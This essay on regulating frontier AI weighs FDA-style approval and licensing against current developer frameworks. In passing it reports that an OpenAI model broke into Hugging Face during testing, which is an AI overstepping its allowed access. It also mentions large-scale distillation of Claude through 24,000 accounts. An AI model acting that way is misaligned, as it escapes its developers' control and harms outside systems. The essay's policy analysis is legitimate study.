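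One objection is that any such estimate would be a guess, and that a company eager to proceed could guess low. Collman and colleagues reply that a guess with a wide margin of error is still an honest description of poor knowledge, and that outsiders could criticise it. That seems right, provided the company also has to publish its reasoning, because a bare "0.1%" would mostly give a false impression of precision.

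Collman and colleagues think disaster is the most likely result of building superintelligence with today's understanding. Many AI researchers would put the risk much lower, but the criticism doesn't depend on the risk being that high. Someone who thought the chance of catastrophe was 1% would also want to know how the company had arrived at its estimate, and at what level of risk it would stop.

The companies do not appear to have published a direct reply. Anthropic's Risk Reports now assess the absolute risk that remains after safeguards, which is closer to what the critics wanted, but its policy still sets no maximum for that risk.

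### How an AI model differs from a drug

*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) examines whether the FDA's approach, which it calls approval regulation, would work for frontier models. Under this approach, a regulator makes a company test its product, then uses the results to decide whether the company may take the next step. This works for drugs because the regulator can identify the product, the company and the likely harms, and can see whether the company has done the tests. None of these conditions fully holds for AI.

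The FDA approves a drug for a stated use, but a general model has thousands of uses, so there is no single list of benefits and risks to weigh. Its developer can try to block the dangerous uses, but anyone who gets past the filters has the whole model. Users can also retrain it or connect it to other software, which may change the risk after the regulator has finished testing. Approving only the safe uses may therefore not work, so the decision about the model as a whole matters more than it does for a drug. Withholding the model is also a greater loss, because the company gives up the good uses along with the bad ones.

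Nobody can recall a model whose weights are public the way Merck recalled Vioxx. Fast Company's *You can't recall AI like a defective drug* adds that others can partly copy even a model that stays on a company's own servers. Anthropic found that three Chinese developers had used 24,000 accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to train their own models to imitate it. A developer can still switch off a model that it hosts, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 in June 2026. But it can't stop an open model after release, so the decision to release one matters far more than it does for a drug.

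The decision to build also matters more for AI than for drugs. A failed drug sits on a shelf, with little risk that anyone will steal it and use it for something else. Carpenter and Ezell point out that people can steal an unreleased model or build a similar one. Models can also do damage by themselves before release, as when OpenAI's broke into Hugging Face during testing. Safety decisions made only at the point of sale come too late to prevent this kind of harm. Here AI is more like a chemical plant, where a tank of poison is dangerous whether or not the company sells the product.

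The evidence on AI risk is also much weaker than the evidence on drugs. Drug regulators know to look for liver damage, and they can measure how often it happens in a trial with thousands of patients. No one can run a trial that counts AI catastrophes. Suppose that companies had released 100 frontier models without causing a catastrophe. If each model had carried a 3% risk, there would still have been about a 5% chance of that record (0.97^100). The record would therefore be compatible with a risk that no airline or drug company could defend, and the next model would be more capable than any of the 100.

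Chemical engineers face rare disasters too, but they can calculate how far a gas cloud will spread. AI developers have no method as reliable. They mostly test for dangers that someone has already thought of, and Carpenter and Ezell warn that this can fail badly. Before the 2008 financial crisis, for example, regulators' stress tests did not include a large enough fall in house prices.

Weak evidence makes it harder to choose when to stop, and easier for a company to put off the choice. It also makes the choice more important, because the first clear evidence of danger might be a catastrophe. A developer can't count on an earlier warning like the 82 deaths that led Pfizer to abandon torcetrapib. When the FDA is uncertain about a drug, it withholds approval until the company has done more tests. Applied strictly to AI, the same rule could block every frontier model indefinitely, since the missing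 evidence may be impossible to collect. A regulator would have to decide what weaker evidence was good enough, which is partly a political question.

Drug makers also have the advantage of answering to the same regulator. Pfizer gains nothing by copying a rival's careless trials, because the FDA can refuse the rival's drug. Companies also have a reason to behave well because they will need the regulator's approval for future products. An AI developer that holds back, however, may lose its customers to a less careful company. This risk makes a decision that binds all developers more important than it would otherwise be, and reduces the importance of one developer's decision to stop, at least when a rival is about to release something similar. It is the strongest reason for wanting a regulator.

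### Licensing AI like a drug

People have proposed an FDA for AI since at least 2023, when the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus recommended one to Congress. In October 2026, Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, called for an FDA-style approval system (Shibu 2026, *He Helped Create Modern AI*).

Such a system would move the decision about release from the seller to a regulator with nothing to sell. It would also give companies a reason, long before that decision, to run more tests and run them properly, because the regulator would probably demand more proof than they would demand of themselves. Under today's frameworks, a developer that tests more thoroughly may only find reasons to delay its own product.

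Fast Company argues that drug regulation is an unsuitable model for AI for three reasons. Bringing a drug to market costs an average of $1.1 billion, so regulators have a manageable number of companies to watch, whereas people can modify AI models on ordinary computers. AI models are also easy to copy and impossible to recall. And they improve so quickly that a model would be obsolete before a drug-style review had finished.

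The point about barriers to entry is true of AI in general but less true of the frontier. Training the most capable models takes so much computing power that only a few companies can afford it. Carpenter and Ezell think this could make approval workable, because a regulator could keep track of a small number of firms, and the companies that supply computing power might notice an undeclared training run. But better methods keep reducing the cost of matching an older model. A licence could therefore delay a dangerous capability, perhaps by a year or two, but would be unlikely to contain it permanently. Developers in countries that don't require a licence would limit its effect further.

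If a company can't recall a product after discovering a problem, the case for checking it before release seems stronger, not weaker. Fast Company is right that monitoring after release is then less useful, but monitoring is only one part of how the FDA works.

The objection about speed assumes that the pace of releases is fixed. Fast Company notes that Anthropic released two major versions of Claude within ten weeks, but Anthropic chose that schedule and would have to choose another under a licensing system. Drug development is slow partly because regulators insist on long trials, and many supporters of AI licensing want it to slow down every developer in the country. The objection is stronger when applied to foreign rivals, who could carry on at the old speed.

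The Washington Examiner's *Trump should keep AI free from bureaucratic control* argues that FDA approval has held back promising medicines and that a government veto would do the same to promising uses of AI. The studies of drug approval support part of this argument, since the FDA's usual standard of proof is probably much too strict for deadly cancers. They also suggest that the right standard depends on what could go wrong. A reviewer might reasonably approve a slightly better chatbot in days but spend months on a model that could help make a virus more dangerous.

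Carpenter and Ezell's doubts are more practical. The main obstacles they see are that a regulator would struggle to enforce strict testing and that there are no agreed indicators of catastrophic risk to test against. Even the FDA has trouble with enforcement. Companies promised 85 further studies of drugs approved in 2008, but had completed only 26 of them five years later. Carpenter and Ezell conclude that the conditions for an effective system may not exist yet, but they don't think the obstacles are permanent.

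The FDA took decades to acquire its powers. Under a 1906 law, the federal government could inspect and remove most drugs only after they went on sale. Review before sale began in the 1930s, and companies did not have to prove that their drugs worked until 1962. AI regulators could also start with reporting rules and learn from them. But crises drove some of the changes in drug law, and Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that learning from experience is a poor plan if society can't recover from the first serious failure.

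The United States has been moving towards a system between formal licensing and no licensing. The Center for American Progress describes the export controls on Anthropic's models in June 2026 as an emerging system of "de facto licensing", built by the government in near-total secrecy and without clear authority from Congress. The FDA, by contrast, publishes its rules and explains to each company what it must fix.

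A more formal alternative is a regulator like FINRA, the private body that supervises American stockbrokers. The AI industry and the government could soon agree on one, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. The FRONTIER Act, a bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, takes a related approach. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, who supports the bill, explains that the government would license independent organisations to judge whether a developer's framework is adequate, but would not license the models. IAPP's *A view from DC* notes that the audits would take place after training and that no federal agency would have a veto.

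These audits would therefore not cover the decision to build, and neither would a licence that copied only the FDA's final approval. One proposal comes closer to covering it by requiring developers to evaluate an internal model before using it to develop the next one. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, considers this more practical than a ban on self-improving AI, which would be hard to define. But he is generally sceptical of new regulation and asks who would set the criteria and who would decide that a model was safe enough for that use.

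Drug law offers a partial answer, because the FDA can block a drug's first human trial, when the drug is still years from sale and there is little evidence about it. Proposals for an AI licence often overlook this step. For AI, the equivalent would be to review the plans for a large training run, based on tests of the previous model. Carpenter and Ezell raise the possibility of requiring approval at this stage, and for running the large data centres used for such training.
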